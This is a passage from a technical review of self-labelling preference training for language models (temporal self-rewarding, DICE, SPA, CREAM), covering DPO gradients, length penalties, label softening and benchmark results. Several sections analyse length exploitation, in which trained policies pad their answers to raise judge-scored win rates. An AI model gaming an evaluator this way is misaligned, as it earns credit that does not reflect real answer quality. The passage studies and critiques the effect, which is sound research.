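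### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

Even an accurate judge can't produce a useful pair if all the answers are about equally good. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The vectors the model computes internally to represent the two answers also became more similar. The group's explanation is that preference training makes a model's answers less varied and improves its worst ones along with its best.

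The effect on training follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each update. For a single pair, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(s_c - s_r)\big)\,\big[u_c - u_r\big], \qquad u_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x) \quad \text{for } i = c, r$$

The factor in parentheses is a weight between 0 and 1 that starts each round at one half for every pair. The square brackets contain the change that would make the chosen answer more likely, minus the change that would make the rejected answer more likely. If the two changes are very similar, they nearly cancel.

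When two answers match word for word until one adds a closing summary, the gradients for the shared words cancel exactly, and the pair only trains the model on whether to stop or write the summary. The photography answers that Yuan and colleagues published come close to this case.

Wang and colleagues prove that the difference in square brackets is no larger than a constant times the distance between the two internal representations. They argue that as the representations converge, the gradient vanishes and training collapses. But the proof treats text as if it varied smoothly, and the constant depends on the pair, so it could grow as the distance shrinks. Two paraphrases can also have similar representations but quite different words, and then their gradients need not cancel. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect weaker training, but it doesn't prove that training collapses.

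Their own baseline was still improving when the gap in scores had nearly closed. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 13.3% after the first round to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% in the next three. The same baseline on Qwen 2.5 7B did level off, staying between 20% and 22% in all four rounds.

Similar answers are also harder to label correctly, which may matter as much as the size of the gradient. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on problems it could already solve, so its answers could no longer be ranked by correctness. DPO on the model's own rankings raised accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 7.7 points using a stronger model's rankings and a 0.1-point drop using random ones. On GSM8K, the small model's rankings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.2) with the stronger model's.

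### Answers from past and future models

To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues take rejected answers from an older model and chosen answers from a newer one. Each round begins with seven answers from the current model and seven from the initial model, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of all 14 becomes the rejected one.

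DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes another seven answers to each prompt. The current model grades these too. If the best new answer scores higher than the existing chosen answer, it replaces it. The group then discards the future model and trains the current model again on the updated pairs.

A round therefore needs two DPO runs, so the group compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. It calls the cost equal, which is true for the number of training runs, but the new method writes and grades 42 answers per prompt over two rounds, against 28 over four rounds of the old one. The ablation on Llama 3.1 8B removes the future model and keeps the past one:

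| | Rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 8.8% |
| Past model only | 4 | 25.7% | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| Past and future models | 2 | 27.9% | 29.4% | 14.6% |

The past model accounts for 5.8 of the 8 points gained in length-controlled win rate. Wang and colleagues reason that the current model's answers all score highly after some training, so a worse rejected answer widens the gap more than a better chosen one could. They didn't test the future model on its own.

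Accuracy on mathematics, science, factual and coding tests also rose slightly, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw slight losses. The advantage over ordinary self-rewarding was smaller for Llama 3.1 70B (38.7% against 35.6%).

The method has no rule to control answer length, and its use of old answers may encourage length exploitation. The initial model's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,324 characters, rising to 1,820 after one round. Rejected answers from the initial model will therefore often be shorter than the chosen ones, and DPO can widen the difference just by making answers longer.

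The results fit that worry. The group ran the method on five models that judged their own responses, and twice more on Llama 3.1 8B with an outside judge, Auto-J. The raw win rate rose from the first round to the second in all seven runs, but the length-controlled rate fell in four. With the larger version of Auto-J, the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9% while the raw rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%. With self-judging, the length-controlled rate fell less on Mistral 7B (32.1% to 30.6%) and rose on Llama 3.1 8B. The length rule from meta-rewarding would be an obvious addition, but the group did not combine the two methods.

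### Whether to keep training the judge

Developers in 2026 still disagree about whether the judge should change during training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial policy because a fixed judge gives a stable signal. *SCOPE* (2026) also freezes the judge, and keeps the contrast between answers by changing the prompts, discarding any on which the policy's average score is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting but doesn't remove its biases. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) warns that relying too heavily on a frozen self-judge makes the model converge on that judge's preferences, and uses the judge's scores only to adjust another reward.

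*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a fixed judge causes a plateau. In this system, one model writes difficult prompts, another answers them, and a separate reward model scores the answers, so it is not strictly self-labelling. Scores rose for ten rounds when the reward model kept training. When it was frozen, they kept pace for three rounds, then levelled off and finished 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks.

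Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs labeled by how the answers were produced, rather than on its own verdicts. They assume that the model trained to answer prompts gives better answers than the model trained to write them, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. These labels don't depend on the judge, but they can still be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, which they used as an outside standard, agreed with the labels based on the two models' roles in 88% of cases at first and about 66% later. It agreed with the subtask labels in only 21% of cases in the first round, but in 70–80% by the later rounds.

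*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (October 2026) describes a system that tries to detect which of the two problems is occurring. It starts from *EvoLM* (2026), which alternates between training the policy and training a generator that writes a new rubric for each prompt, while the judge that applies the rubrics stays fixed. Chen, Jiang and colleagues reran EvoLM with Qwen3 8B and found that, for most of training, between 27% and 32% of prompts produced answers with identical scores. The share reached 44% by the end. The policy learned nothing from these prompts, because the training method uses only differences in score within a group of answers.

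Their own system, RACE, measures how much the wording and meaning of the tied answers differ. If the answers are nearly the same, RACE skips the prompt. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the problem and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the rubric generator. RACE beat the best fixed-schedule method on all eight tasks the group tested. But it rewards a new rubric for widening the score gap between the two answers while keeping the old rubric's ranking, even though the old rubric could barely separate them. In an exact tie, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better, so RACE can reward the generator for widening an arbitrary difference.

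## Labels computed from the model's own probabilities in DICE and SPA

Written grades cluster at the top of the scale and often tie. A score computed from the model's probabilities rarely has either problem, and it needs no rubric or judge training. However, it is sensitive to response length because it adds up a gain or loss for every token. Two groups proposed labels of this kind in June 2024. Chen and colleagues built DICE around a correction for length, and Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Spread Preference Annotation*, introduced SPA, a method for getting more use out of a small set of seed labels.

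### Who supplied the seed labels

Both methods need initial preference pairs from an outside source, and both groups took theirs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Its labels come from GPT-4, although both groups describe them as human. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

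The developers of Zephyr, an open chat model based on Mistral 7B, turned these scores into pairs by taking the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls training on such pairs distillation from more capable models rather than learning from human feedback. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also names GPT-4 as the annotator.

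GPT-4 is a reasonable stand-in for a human rater. Cui and colleagues tested it on 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with individual raters 59.7% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. Ties counted as a third verdict, so chance agreement was 33%. But they warn that AI feedback can favour answers of a certain length or style.

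GPT-4's judgments also seem to matter more than the answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared training on UltraFeedback answers from only the strongest, mid-ranked or weakest models, and found little difference in the results. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so a policy that has learned GPT-4's preferences from the seed labels starts with an advantage on that benchmark.

### One round of DICE

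Chen and colleagues started from two models that already had DPO training on UltraFeedback: Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. They drew about 10,000 pairs at random from the same dataset to supply prompts and seed pairs for every round. A round has six steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. Each answer gets a score, which is its implicit reward minus a penalty for its length.
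3. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. A search over penalty strengths repeats step 3 until the chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average.
5. The group mixes the resulting pairs with seed pairs, a technique called *experience replay*. Seed pairs make up half the mixture for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3.
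6. DPO trains the current policy on 9,600 pairs from the mixture, with a copy of that policy as the reference model.

The new policy then starts the next round. The main experiments ran for two rounds.

In round t, the score in step 2 is

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y|x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here |y| is the length of the answer in characters and α is the penalty per character. The search in step 4 looks for the α that brings the average length difference closest to zero:

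$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|y_c| - |y_r|\,\big]\Big|$$

This search takes little compute, because the log-probabilities don't change and only the ranking has to be redone. It also needs no judgments of quality. But it balances only the average difference in length. If half of the chosen answers were 1,000 characters longer than the rejected ones and the other half 1,000 characters shorter, the dataset would still count as perfectly balanced.

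Step 5 includes the seed pairs to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned in the first DPO training. They also reintroduce GPT-4's judgments in every round, so half of Zephyr's training pairs have labels that Zephyr did not make.

### A label that the penalty reverses

Suppose the policy has written a long and a short answer to the same prompt. The numbers are invented except for α, the value the search found for Zephyr's first round. The log-ratio is the logarithm in the formula above, before it is multiplied by β.

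| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 2,000 | 900 |
| Log-ratio | 40 | 20 |
| Penalty at α = 0.023 | 46 | 20.7 |
| Score with β = 1 | −6 | −0.7 |
| Score with β = 0.1 | −42 | −18.7 |

The penalty changes the preferred answer from the long one to the short one. The long answer's additional 1,100 characters raise the log-ratio by 20, but at β = 1 the penalty for them is 25.3. The penalty would be the same whether those characters were padding or a necessary part of the explanation.

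Only the ratio of α to β affects the ranking. At β = 0.1, the longer answer would need a log-ratio 253 higher to tie, so the shorter answer would probably win almost every time. In the experiment, α = 0.023 left the chosen and rejected answers about equally long, which suggests that the penalty's size relative to the rewards was closer to that in the β = 1 row.

### What DICE gained

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. Zephyr started at 12.69 and Llama 3 at 18.20.

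| | Zephyr, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama 3, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Model judge | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Seed pairs only, fixed reference | 13.40 | 4.96 | – | 20.22 | 21.04 | – |
| Seed pairs only, updated reference | 13.40 | 4.58 | – | 22.29 | 22.50 | – |

Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's score by 8.0 points and Llama 3's by 9.4. The resulting Llama 3 model scored above Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct (22.92) and Google's Gemini Pro (24.38). Training further on the seed pairs instead ruined Zephyr in the second round, possibly through overfitting, but raised Llama 3's score by 4.3 points. Nearly half of DICE's gain on Llama 3 was therefore available without self-labelling.

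The model-judge baseline is weak. Each policy graded its own answers with the rubric from Yuan and colleagues, but without the judge training that their method depends on. Chen and colleagues also suspect that whole-number scores are too coarse to distinguish between good answers. The comparison favours implicit rewards over an untrained judge but doesn't show whether they would beat a trained one.

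The group also chose its settings using AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark in the table. For each method, including the baselines, it tried β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 and kept whichever scored higher, but DICE had an additional setting to tune, the share of replayed pairs. The group then tested the same models, unchanged, on Arena-Hard, with Mistral Large 2 as the judge instead of a GPT-4 model. The length-controlled score rose from 10.2 to 18.5 for Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 for Llama 3, and the replay share that worked best on one benchmark also worked best on the other. These results make it unlikely that tuning produced the gains.

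In the third round, most of the improvement disappeared. Zephyr finished 1.3 points above its starting score and Llama 3 finished 2.4 points above. Chen and colleagues list the lack of improvement beyond three iterations as a limitation. They count the original DPO training as the first iteration, so self-labelling helped for only two rounds. They suspect that reusing the same prompts caused this, but they didn't test new ones.

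The moving baseline could also have contributed to the third-round drop, since that round's scores reflect only what the second round changed. But the Llama 3 run with the model judge also lost almost five points in its third round, and written grades don't use a baseline. The two drops probably had at least one cause in common, such as the repeated prompts.

### Where the improvement comes from

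Without the penalty, the chosen answers in Zephyr's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, a large gap for a model whose answers average 1,444 characters. One likely cause is that the implicit reward sums over tokens, so taking the extremes of 16 answers tends to pair a very long one with a very short one. Chen and colleagues attribute length bias in preference training to human annotators who like verbose answers, but that doesn't explain this gap, because GPT-4 was the annotator and their own analysis found UltraFeedback's pairs almost balanced in length.

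The group retrained Zephyr for one round with different penalties, with and without replay:

| Replayed share | Penalty α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |
| Half | 0 | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |
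| Half | 0.046 | 14.91% | 10.80% | 1,185 |

Without the penalty or replay, the length-controlled score rose by only 0.6 points over the starting model, while the raw win rate rose by 4.7 points and the answers grew by almost 80%. This suggests that the plain implicit reward mainly taught the policy to write longer answers. Adding the penalty accounts for 5.6 of the 6.3 points that DICE gained in its first round.

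The penalty is a single number chosen to equalise lengths, so it can't add knowledge about quality. It must be uncovering a signal that was already in the implicit reward but masked by length. The raw win rates support this reading. Without replay, the penalised labels produced answers 461 characters shorter than the unpenalised ones, yet the judge preferred them more often even before any correction for length, which is the opposite of what would happen if it simply favoured long answers.

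Doubling the penalty lost most of the benefit. Answers shrank to 876 characters without replay, and the raw win rate fell below its starting value of 10.71%. The useful range for α is fairly narrow because rewarding brevity is no better a guide to quality than rewarding length. The researchers also had to choose the target for α, and they decided that chosen and rejected answers should be equally long on average. If better answers to these prompts need more words, the penalty discards some correct labels.

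Where the length penalty is applied also matters. An earlier method puts it in the DPO loss and does not change the labels. Chen and colleagues tried this method on the unpenalised pairs and reached 16.3% at best. Its stronger setting kept answers to 2,030 characters, slightly shorter than DICE's 2,109 without replay, but its length-controlled score was 16.0% against DICE's 18.9%. Since the answers were similar in length, the difference in score must come largely from which answers the labels marked as better.

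However, balanced labels did not guarantee stable answer lengths. When the group ran the same search on the model judge's labels, the best penalty was zero, which suggests that those labels did not favour longer answers on average. Yet Chen and colleagues report in the first version of the paper that Zephyr's answers grew to 2,572 characters after one round of training on those labels and 2,916 after two. Even when Zephyr was trained on the penalised pairs, using IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, led to answers of 2,729 characters. Llama 3's answers reached 2,427 characters under DICE, compared with about 1,750 after training on seed pairs alone. Part of the growth evidently comes from the training procedure rather than the labels, so checking that a dataset is balanced won't reveal all length exploitation.

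Replay contributed less than the penalty. In Zephyr's first round it added 0.15 points to the penalised score, well within the noise. It seems to have mattered more in the second round, because without it Zephyr's best score over both rounds was still 18.88%. For Llama 3, replaying a tenth of the data gave 27.55%, compared with 26.93% without replay. Larger shares lowered the score, down to 22.57% when seed pairs made up three quarters of the mixture. The group's explanation is that Llama 3 writes better answers and so needs the old data less.

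Chen and colleagues think that one of the main sources of improvement is training on answers newly sampled from the current policy. DPO can reduce its loss on a pair to almost zero by making the rejected answer extremely unlikely, without making other bad answers less likely. Suppose the policy gives probability p to a bad answer that never appears in a fixed dataset. Unless training happens to lower p, the probability of a good answer can't exceed 1 − p. If p is large, sampling from the current policy will soon produce the bad answer, and the next round of training can lower its probability.

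That argument works only if the labels identify the bad answer. Fresh answers were clearly not enough on their own, since the run that used them without the length penalty or replay gained only 0.6 points, while the run with the penalty and the same sampling gained 6.2. DICE needs both fresh answers and labels that carry some information about quality, and its labels do so only after the correction for length. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on about 70% of a sample of DICE's pairs, which is some independent evidence that the labels carry this information.

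### How SPA spreads a small labelled set

Kim and colleagues asked how few seed labels a policy needs before it can label the rest itself. They started with a Mistral 7B model that had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. They trained it with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3.3% of the dataset, to produce the first policy. For the remaining data, they kept the prompts and discarded GPT-4's labels. They then ran three rounds of self-labelling on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts, without repeating any.

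The policy writes only two answers to each prompt, so the pair is not the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from a larger sample. The answer with the higher implicit reward becomes the chosen one. The main experiments have no length penalty, and the group instead capped answers at 300 tokens, about 900 characters, during sampling.

The main difference from DICE is the baseline for scoring. SPA always compares the current policy with the original instruction-tuned model, π₋₁ in the notation used earlier. The log-ratio then splits into one term for each round of training:

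$$\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}{\pi_{-1}(y|x)} = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y|x)}$$

The first term (i = 0) is the change the seed labels caused, and it stays in the sum in every later round. DICE uses only the last term, so SPA's labels should stay closer to the seed labels. However, the terms from self-labelling also accumulate and could eventually outweigh the first. Both methods use the previous policy as the reference model in the DPO loss.

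Kim and colleagues tested the choice of baseline by training the same round-one policy on four sets of labels. The policy's length-controlled win rate was 10.57% before this training. It rose to 15.08% with the original model as the baseline, 13.73% with the previous model, and 12.83% with no baseline, when the label depended only on which answer the policy gave the higher probability. Labels from PairRM, a separate ranking model trained on about 500,000 preference pairs, gave 13.57%. The original model looks like a better baseline than the previous one, but the gap is only 1.35 points. When the group repeated the full method with three different draws of 2,000 seed labels, the scores after two rounds were 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%.

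### Discounting doubtful labels

A policy trained on 2,000 pairs will mislabel many new ones, so SPA weakens the labels that look least certain. While DPO is running, the policy's own implicit rewards give a probability p = σ(s_c − s_r) that the label is right. SPA treats the 10% of pairs with the lowest p as doubtful, and trains on them as if the label had a one-in-ten chance of being reversed:

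$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,0.9\log p + 0.1\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

SPA makes only a small correction for doubtful pairs and doesn't reverse or discard any of them. For a doubtful pair, the weight 1 − p in the DPO gradient becomes 0.9 − p. The weight falls from 0.45 to 0.35 at p = 0.55 and reaches zero at p = 0.9, so training doesn't push p all the way to 1 on a doubtful label. SPA applies the correction only after the first 20% of training steps, because every p starts at one half.

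The policy in training began as a copy of the model that made the labels, so it is likely to share that model's mistakes. To get a somewhat different opinion, SPA estimates how a more strongly trained policy would judge the pair. It takes the logits, the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities, and extends the change from the reference model:

$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

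If training has raised a token's logit from 2.0 to 2.4, SPA with λ = ½ extrapolates it to 2.6. SPA used ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second and ⅛ in the third. DPO has to compute both sets of logits anyway, so the extra judgment adds almost no computation.

But the extra estimate isn't independent, because it comes from the same two models. The correction is aimed at random label errors, which the policy may struggle to fit, so a low p can expose them. The main danger of self-made labels is consistent bias, such as favouring long answers. The policy can learn this pattern and grow confident in it, and extending its logits will probably make it more confident still.

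Correcting the labels had a small measured effect. After three rounds, self-labelling without any correction reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.41%. Smoothing the doubtful labels raised this to 14.70%, and also extending the logits raised it to 15.39%. This improvement of about one percentage point is smaller than the spread between different draws of seed labels. On MT-Bench, the full method scored 6.94, slightly below the 7.09 of the version without extended logits.

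### What SPA gained, and how much was length

| | Seed labels | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0 | 7.58% | 4.72% | 901 |
| DPO on the seed labels | 2,000 | 9.03% | 7.68% | 1,802 |
| SPA, round 1 | 2,000 | 11.88% | 12.95% | 2,150 |
| SPA, round 2 | 2,000 | 16.23% | 19.94% | 2,749 |
| SPA, round 3 | 2,000 | 15.39% | 21.13% | – |
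| DPO on all of UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 11.75% | 10.03% | 1,552 |

SPA beat DPO trained on the whole dataset while using a thirtieth of the labels. This result is less striking because SPA also trained on up to 58,000 self-labelled pairs of new answers, while ordinary DPO used only existing answers by other models. Having GPT-4 label SPA's own answers would test the labels better. The nearest comparison in the paper used PairRM, whose training data included UltraFeedback, to label each round's answers. That run's length-controlled win rate was 11.87%, well below SPA's, but its MT-Bench score of 6.98 was slightly higher. A run using a model judge trained on the 2,000 seed labels had a length-controlled win rate of 9.28%, hardly better than DPO on the seed labels alone.

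SPA did not make the seed labels less important. Kim and colleagues varied their number and ran two rounds each time:

| Seed labels | About 500 | About 1,000 | 2,000 | About 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the seed labels | 7.85% | 7.68% | 9.03% | 11.37% |
| After two rounds of SPA | 10.36% | 12.36% | 16.23% | 18.52% |

Self-labelling added 2.5 points with the smallest seed set and about 7 with each of the two largest. It seems to amplify what the model learned from the seed labels, so it works better when the model has learned more from them. A version with no seed labels scored answers by how much instruction tuning had changed their probabilities from the base model's. It raised Mistral 7B Instruct from 10.14% to only 11.59%.

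In the third round, the raw win rate kept rising while the length-controlled rate fell by 0.8 points, a familiar sign of length exploitation. Fresh prompts did not prevent this, which is weak evidence against the idea that repeated prompts alone caused DICE's third-round losses. Kim and colleagues stopped after two rounds for most of the other models they tested because they had seen no further improvement.

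SPA argues that longer answers can't explain its gains, since length-controlled win rates rose on every model tested. This is convincing for Mistral 7B but much less so for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where self-labelling raised the raw win rate from 25.39% to 34.84% but the length-controlled rate only from 24.17% to 25.03%. Longer answers probably account for most of the raw gain on that model.

The 300-token cap on sampled answers did little to limit length. By the second round, the policy's answers on AlpacaEval were about three times that long. The cap may even have made answers longer, because an answer cut off at 300 tokens has no ending, and choosing it over a shorter, complete one could teach the policy to keep writing. The paper doesn't test this.

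The SPA paper tests a length penalty like the one in DICE, but weaker, with α between 0.001 and 0.01. With the penalty, answers after two rounds shrank from 2,749 to 2,448 characters, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.23% to 14.46%. In DICE, the penalty raised that rate by more than five points. The methods also form pairs differently. SPA chooses between two capped answers, while DICE chooses from 16 uncapped ones, so length can influence SPA's labels less and there may have been less length bias to correct. The drop in win rate may also be noise, since it is about as large as the variation between seed draws.

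The SPA paper prints three sample answers from each stage of training and describes SPA's as more detailed and informative. They are more detailed, but the one about Larry Page contains several errors. When asked who he is, the instruction-tuned model correctly answered that he graduated from the University of Michigan. SPA's answer is several times as long, but it places his first degree at Stanford, has him becoming chief executive of Alphabet in 2019, the year he left that job, and names him *Time*'s Person of the Year, which he has never been.

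## Labels that change from round to round in CREAM and SCIR

DICE and SPA both stopped improving after about two rounds of self-labelling. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed temporal self-rewarding, attribute this kind of stall to unreliable labels. When two answers are about equally good, a labeller that has to pick a winner will pick more or less arbitrarily, and DPO then trains on that choice as if it were certain. The trained policy labels the next round, so errors can build up. CREAM tries to limit this by checking whether successive versions of a model rank the same answers in the same order.

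### Labels that minimise the loss

The DPO loss depends on the policy and on the labels. Ordinary preference training fixes the labels and adjusts the policy. Wang and colleagues describe self-labelling as minimising the same loss over both, in alternating steps:

1. Hold the policy fixed and give each pair whichever label makes the loss smaller.
2. Hold the labels fixed and train the policy to make the loss smaller.

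For a pair of answers, let g be the implicit reward of the first minus that of the second. The loss is −log σ(g) if the label favours the first answer and −log σ(−g) if it favours the second. The first expression is smaller whenever g is positive, so the label that minimises the loss favours the answer with the higher implicit reward. SPA uses this labelling rule, and so does DICE, apart from its length penalty. The loop therefore resembles self-training, an older technique in which a classifier labels new examples with its own best guesses and then trains on them.

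Wang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges. Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss can't go below zero, so its value must approach a limit. But the theorem covers only the value of the loss, and a low loss only means that the policy agrees strongly with its labels.

Suppose the policy slightly prefers the worse of two answers, by 0.2. The correct label would give a loss of 0.80 and the wrong one gives 0.60, so step 1 picks the wrong label. Step 2 then strengthens this preference to, say, 2.0, which lowers the loss to 0.13. The loss fell in both steps, as the theorem guarantees, but the policy's mistaken preference became ten times as large.

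Even the convergence of the loss depends on conditions that real training doesn't meet. The proof assumes that step 2 finds the exact minimum, and it compares losses across rounds as if the answers stayed the same. In practice, the policy writes new answers every round, and the initial loss on these can be higher than the final loss on the old ones.

### The decline of Llama 2

The group tested the loop on Llama 3 and Llama 2 models in the 7B class. They first trained each model to imitate about 3,400 examples from Open Assistant. They then collected about 21,000 prompts from Open Assistant and the training sets of five tests: two sets of ARC science questions, OpenBookQA (also science), SIQA (everyday social situations) and GSM8K (grade-school math). The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair.

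All five tests have answer keys, so a model can't raise its score by writing longer answers or by appealing to a model judge. This makes the results easier to interpret than win rates on AlpacaEval.

There were no seed preference labels. The implicit reward in the first round measures how much the imitation training changed an answer's probability, as in the version of SPA without seed labels. Later rounds keep the same baseline, the model before imitation training.

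The table gives average accuracy on the five tests, in percent.

| | Llama 3, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 2, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, implicit-reward labels | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Plain loop, rubric labels | 80.24 | 77.62 | 77.17 | – | – | – |
| Plain loop with a simple penalty | 80.24 | 81.03 | 81.81 | 49.35 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
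| Labels softened by a hand-set constant | 80.24 | 80.89 | 81.29 | 49.35 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| External reward model | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

The paper calls the plain loop SRLM, after the self-rewarding language models of Yuan and colleagues, but the labels in those rows are implicit rewards. The version with written grades from a rubric is P-SRLM, in the second row here. Wang and colleagues preferred implicit rewards because they considered 7B models too weak to grade in words, and P-SRLM did lose 2.6 points in its first round. However, they mention no judging examples in the seed data, so P-SRLM's judge was probably untrained, like the one in DICE's comparison. The fall from 49.35 to 40.08 was measured with implicit-reward labels on a small model, so it doesn't show that the original 70B method fails.

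Most of Llama 2's decline came in the second round. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell by about 14 points on each of the three science tests but by less than three on SIQA and GSM8K. The larger Llama 2 13B also declined, from 55.41 to 49.33, but its biggest drop was on GSM8K, from 36.1 to 20.8.

The last row of the table shows that the labels were at fault. It uses the same loop, but InternLM2, a separately trained reward model, scores the answers. With these labels, Llama 2 gained ten points instead of losing nine. The group also used the answer keys to make the labels more accurate, so the row shows what good labels can do but doesn't fairly compare reward models with implicit rewards. Even with these labels, Llama 3 lost a point in the second round, mostly because its GSM8K score fell by almost five.

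### Turning agreement into softer labels

CREAM scores the five answers to each prompt twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round, and compares the two rankings. Here is an invented example:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank under the current model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank under the previous model | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Five answers make ten pairs. The two models order seven of them the same way and three differently (A and C, B and C, D and E). Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank agreement, is the difference between those counts divided by the total:

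$$\tau = \frac{7-3}{10} = 0.4$$

CREAM rescales this to a *consistency rate*, C = (τ + 1)/2 = 0.7, which is just the share of pairs that both models order the same way. It then averages the rate over all prompts. If the average is also 0.7, every pair in that round trains with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,0.7\log\sigma(s_c - s_r)\; -\; 0.3\log\sigma(s_r - s_c)$$

The current model's ranking makes A the chosen answer and E the rejected one. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing their implicit rewards apart. The softened loss is lowest when σ(s_c − s_r) = 0.7, a gap of 0.85, and training narrows the gap if it gets wider than that. The weight on the first update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.2. SPA softens labels in the same way, but by a fixed amount and only for the least certain tenth of its pairs.

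CREAM uses one rate for the whole dataset, so it can't single out the ambiguous pairs that motivated the method. In the example, both models rank A above E, yet CREAM softens that label as much as any other. When the researchers gave each prompt its own rate, Llama 3 finished at 82.24 instead of 83.37. They explain that a dataset-wide average has less variance. Softening only the labels for prompts with a rate of 0.9 or below gave 83.38, practically the same as softening all of them.

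### What the softening achieved

On Llama 2, CREAM finished 10.4 points above the plain loop but only 1.2 points above its own starting score, so most of its benefit there came from preventing the collapse. Two simpler methods recovered most of the 10.4 points, 8.0 with a penalty on large gaps between the two answers and 9.9 with a hand-set constant in place of C.

CREAM has a clearer advantage on Llama 3, where it beat the hand-set constant by two points. Yet in the second round CREAM computed a rate of 0.92, and one of the constants tested was 0.9, which gives almost the same loss. The difference presumably comes from the first round or from chance, and the accuracy tables have no error bars. A smaller step size doesn't seem to explain the gain, because scaling down the ordinary DPO loss gave 81.32 at best.

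The plain loop and CREAM differ far more in consistency. On Llama 3, the plain loop had a consistency rate of 0.39 in the first round and 0.46 in the second, while CREAM had 0.73 and 0.92. Two unrelated rankings would average 0.5, so successive models in the plain loop agreed slightly less than they would by chance. They chose the same best and worst answers out of five 3% of the time in the first round and 12% in the second, compared with 5% by chance. CREAM's models did so 19% and 59% of the time.

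The first-round figures should be read with some caution, because there is little reason to expect the two rankings they compare to match. In that round the previous model is also the baseline, so all its implicit rewards are zero, and CREAM uses its log-probabilities to rank answers instead. The rate therefore compares how much imitation training raised an answer's probability with how probable the answer was to begin with.

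The paper also gives two rates for CREAM's first round, 0.73 in the main comparison and 0.39 in an appendix on the training samples. The lower rate is the same as the plain loop's. Training plausibly used it, since both methods start from the same model and compute the rate before the first update. A rate below one half puts more weight on the reversed label, so at 0.39 the loss is lowest when the policy gives the chosen answer only a 39% chance of being the better one. Wang and colleagues call this rate acceptable. But if they trained with it, Llama 3 was trained mildly against its own labels in the first round and still gained 1.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that CREAM works by learning from reliable labels.

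The appendix also reports three more rounds for Llama 3. Accuracy under the plain loop fell to 79.32, then 75.55, then 68.59. CREAM peaked at 83.65 in its third round and slipped to 83.08 and then 82.73. Softening clearly limited the loss of accuracy over long runs. But the consistency rate did not predict CREAM's decline. It rose from 0.87 in the peak round to 0.89 in the next, when accuracy began to fall.

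### When a labeller is consistently wrong

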